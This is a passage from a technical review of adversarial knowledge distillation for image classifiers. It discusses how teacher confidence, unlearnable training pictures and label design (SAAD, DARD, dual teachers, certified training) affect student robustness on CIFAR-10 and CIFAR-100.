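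To test whether confidence causes the overfitting, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct answer into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. The more they added, the more the student's predictions on attacked pictures depended on which training pictures it had seen, and this instability coincided with overfitting. The test is informative because it kept the teacher the same and changed only its labels.

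Their own explanation is based on attack transfer. An attack on the student counts as transferable if the teacher's output for the attacked picture is closer to its output under a direct attack than to its output for the clean picture. With the Gowal teacher, only 15% of attacks transfer. On the other pictures, the teacher still has high confidence in the correct class while the student fails. But transfer is hard to separate from low confidence, since an attack that moves the teacher's output usually also lowers its confidence.

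Their remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), also acts through confidence. It multiplies each picture's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output for the attacked picture:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(q(x_i')\big)\, L_i$$

Each image is weighted by the entropy of the teacher's output. With three classes, an output of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03 and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has 0.11, so the first image gets about nine times as much weight as the second. IAD, an earlier method, does nearly the opposite, giving the teacher's output more weight when the teacher is confident in the correct class.

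With the Bartoldson teacher, the ResNet-18 student reached 41.8% accuracy under AutoAttack with IAD, 44.9% with IGDM (the method SAAD builds on) and 50.3% with SAAD. Training with TRADES and no teacher gave 46.5%. SAAD thus makes the strongest teacher useful, but a weaker teacher still produced better students. With a larger version of the Chen network, which has 57.7% robust accuracy, students reached 52.6% with IGDM and 52.7% with SAAD.

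### Pictures the student cannot learn

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm done by confident, correct labels to a fixed set of training pictures. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and took each network at its most robust point. Under attack, all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training pictures, which Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable. The set depends on the student, with 8,979 pictures for a MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a WideResNet-34-10.

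A network can still memorise these pictures late in training. When Lee and Chung shuffled the labels on them, robust test accuracy changed over training in almost the same way as with the correct labels. Shuffling the same number of labels among the learnable pictures severely reduced robust test accuracy. These results agree with the finding on hard pictures in *Regularizing Hard Examples*.

The theory behind the paper uses a two-class problem. Each picture consists of several patches. One patch carries a signal, which points along a direction $u$ in learnable pictures and along $v$ in unlearnable ones, and its sign gives the class. The other patches are random noise. The student is a two-layer network whose output simplifies to a sum of cubes over its weight vectors $w_r$ and the patches $x_j$:

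$$f(X) = \sum_r \sum_j \langle w_r, x_j\rangle^3$$

The "good" teacher's weights have no component along $v$, so it cannot detect that signal. Both teachers are confident on learnable pictures. On unlearnable ones, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of 0.5, while the "bad" teacher detects $v$ and gives the correct class a probability of nearly 1.

The argument follows the gradient, which is again the student's probability for the correct class, $p$, minus the teacher's, $q$. Training goes through three stages:

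1. The student learns $u$ early on, because that direction dominates the gradient. The learnable pictures are then mostly correct and have little further influence.
2. On an unlearnable picture, the student's score is near 0, so $p$ is about 0.5. With the good teacher the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the weights hardly move. With the bad teacher it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which keeps pushing the score up.
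3. The student cannot raise the score through $v$, so its weights grow along the noise in that particular picture until it has memorised the noise.

An attacker can then add the memorised noise pattern to a new picture and outweigh the signal the student learned properly. Lee and Chung prove that, on new learnable pictures, the student's error under attack approaches 0 with the good teacher but is at least about one half with the bad one. The guarantee for the good teacher holds for longer than a student with the bad teacher takes to memorise the noise. One-hot labels act like the bad teacher, so the same proof covers robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training.

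In the model, the training attack can change only the signal patch, a restriction that real adversarial training doesn't have. The attacker at test time can change any patch, so the student never trains against the attack that defeats it, which makes the failure easier to produce.

Experiments on real pictures support the mechanism all the same. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set with unlearnable pictures. Students of the Gowal teacher overfitted more and more, while students of the Chen teacher stayed stable. The size of the attack mattered too. At a limit of 2/255, only 38 pictures were unlearnable, and students of the four teachers in the earlier table scored between 79.5% and 81.4% under attack. At 8/255, the scores followed the teachers' entropy on the unlearnable pictures:

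| Teacher | Entropy on unlearnable pictures | Student under attack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1.91 | 55.5 |
| Rebuffi | 1.58 | 53.5 |
| Bartoldson | 0.87 | 44.4 |
| Gowal | 0.20 | 41.9 |

Across 19 teachers from RobustBench, this entropy had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's robust accuracy did not help in choosing a teacher. Measuring the entropy takes little compute, because a single adversarially trained network can approximate the unlearnable set well.

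The choice of teacher also mattered more than the choice of method. Averaged over ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM, students had 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with a low-entropy teacher and 50.6% with a high-entropy one. These figures are from the end of training, and using each student's best checkpoint would shrink the gap. Under PGD, adding back the accuracy each group lost late in training reduces the gap from 12.5 to about 5.8 points.

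### What remains of the capacity gap

Teachers of the same size can produce students with very different robustness. The low-entropy teacher in that comparison is a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal, and its RSLAD student reached 38.4% under AutoAttack. The Rebuffi teacher has the same architecture, and its RSLAD student reached 50.9% in Lee and Chung's earlier paper.

A teacher's confident labels can harm a student even when the two models are the same size. Lee and Chung distilled a ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18, using two versions of the teacher from the same training run. The version with the highest robust accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, while the final, overfitted version increased it. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) had also found that students become most robust when the teacher's training stops early.

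The student's capacity still matters in the newer account, because it determines which pictures the student cannot learn. A large teacher does harm when it is confident on those pictures, but it can work well when it is unsure about them. This may explain Zi's saturation result. The two largest of the six teachers came from a different research group and were trained with a different method than the other four, so they may have differed in confidence as well as size.

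### Two teachers, or two outputs from one

A robust teacher is less accurate on clean pictures than an ordinary network, and its student inherits this weakness. Dual-teacher methods add an ordinary teacher for the clean pictures. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, train the student with the loss

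$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),\,q_{\text{clean}}\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),\,q_{\text{robust}}\big) + \beta F$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $F$ measures how far the student's internal features are from the teacher's. One version matches only the robust teacher's features and the other matches both teachers'.

On CIFAR-10, the single-teacher baseline had 83.3% clean accuracy and 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Using both teachers' features raised these to 84.0% and 51.9%, so the second teacher improved clean accuracy without reducing robustness. For students much smaller than a quarter of the teacher's size, the single robust teacher gave better robustness, perhaps because a small network cannot match two very different teachers.

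A variant of SAAD gets a similar benefit from one teacher by adding ordinary distillation on clean images, mainly those on which the teacher is confident under attack. With the Bartoldson teacher, this raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 85.5% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points.

Another option is to combine the teacher's outputs for the clean and the attacked picture in one label. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, describe such a balanced label, although their printed training objective includes only the output for the clean picture. They also changed the training attack, which concentrates first on pictures the student still gets right and gradually gives more weight to those it gets wrong. With a ResNet-18 student, they report:

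| Method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 81.3 | 46.6 | 58.6 | 20.9 |
| ARD | 84.0 | 45.8 | 59.5 | 21.5 |
| DARD | 83.6 | 47.8 | 61.1 | 23.4 |

DARD gains two points over ARD on each dataset, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the label from that of the attack. DARD's results are also below those of RSLAD in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used a different teacher.

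CGARD tests the combination of two outputs more cleanly. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.8% when the student was trained on either the teacher's output for the attacked picture or its output for the picture that was easier for it, and 52.5% when trained on both. Goldblum and colleagues had found that ARD did worse when the teacher's output for the clean picture was replaced with its output for the attacked one, so the output for the attacked picture seems to help only when combined with another output.

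### Certified robustness

Soft labels can also help to train networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combines the ARD term with the layer-by-layer bounds used in certified training:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,D\big(q(x)\|p(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}$$

The first term uses an actual attack, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss. The second term is a guaranteed upper bound on that loss, but is usually too high. Recent certified training combines the two because training on the bound alone greatly reduces clean accuracy. AD-CERT replaces the one-hot label with the teacher's soft label in the first term only, so the second term doesn't use the teacher. Teacher and student have the same architecture.

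Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks. Distilling the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than distilling its internal features. Both methods use distillation, so this difference does not measure the advantage of soft labels over one-hot labels.

### Ranking of wrong classes or lower confidence

A robust teacher's label differs from a one-hot label in two ways. It ranks the wrong classes, for example by putting dog above truck for a picture of a cat, and it gives the correct class less probability on hard pictures. Zi and colleagues compared three kinds of label within RSLAD:

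| Label | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, best version (%) | AutoAttack, final version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform smoothing | 85.7 | 47.9 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.0 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Robust teacher | 83.4 | 51.5 | 51.3 |

The robust teacher beats uniform smoothing by 3.6 points, but its labels contain both a ranking of the wrong classes and a confidence that varies from picture to picture, so either could explain the gain. The ordinary teacher also ranks the wrong classes, yet it did worst. Its labels are close to one-hot at temperature 1, so little of the ranking reaches the student. Chen and Lee got better results from an ordinary teacher when they softened its labels.

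Seguin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes matters. They kept a robust teacher's highest logits for each picture and either shuffled the remaining ones or replaced them with their average. Most studies of class similarity lack a shuffled control. Even slight changes of this kind could reduce the student's robustness or remove it completely, and they conclude that the ranking is essential.

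However, their students trained only on clean pictures. The teacher's logits are such a student's only source of robustness, so it has to copy them closely. A student in ARD or RSLAD also trains on adversarial examples made against it, and may depend much less on the details of the label. Shuffling each picture's logits at random also gives the student noise to fit, which could itself do harm.

Evidence that confidence matters comes from adversarial training. When Lee and Chung mixed the correct answer into the teacher's labels, the student became less stable, even though the ranking of the wrong classes did not change. For example, mixing (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) equally with the one-hot label gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and dog still gets three times as much as truck. Their two-class theory also explains the difference between good and bad teachers without any ranking, since there is only one wrong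 class. Smoothing by difficulty improved robustness without ranking the wrong classes either.

The best teachers' labels also give little information about how the classes rank on the pictures that matter most. On unlearnable pictures, the Chen teacher's labels have an entropy of 1.91, equivalent to an even split over nearly seven of the ten classes.

The evidence for confidence is therefore stronger in adversarial training, at least on CIFAR-10. The ranking may matter more when there are many similar classes. *ADS-C* (2026), which studies how to stop others from copying a classifier through its outputs, softened teacher labels on two datasets until the median confidence was 0.42. The student's clean accuracy rose by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and fell by 5.2 points on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the difference to how much information the teacher's wrong-class probabilities contain. Applying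 the control suggested earlier for ADR to RSLAD on CIFAR-100 could test whether the same pattern holds for robustness.
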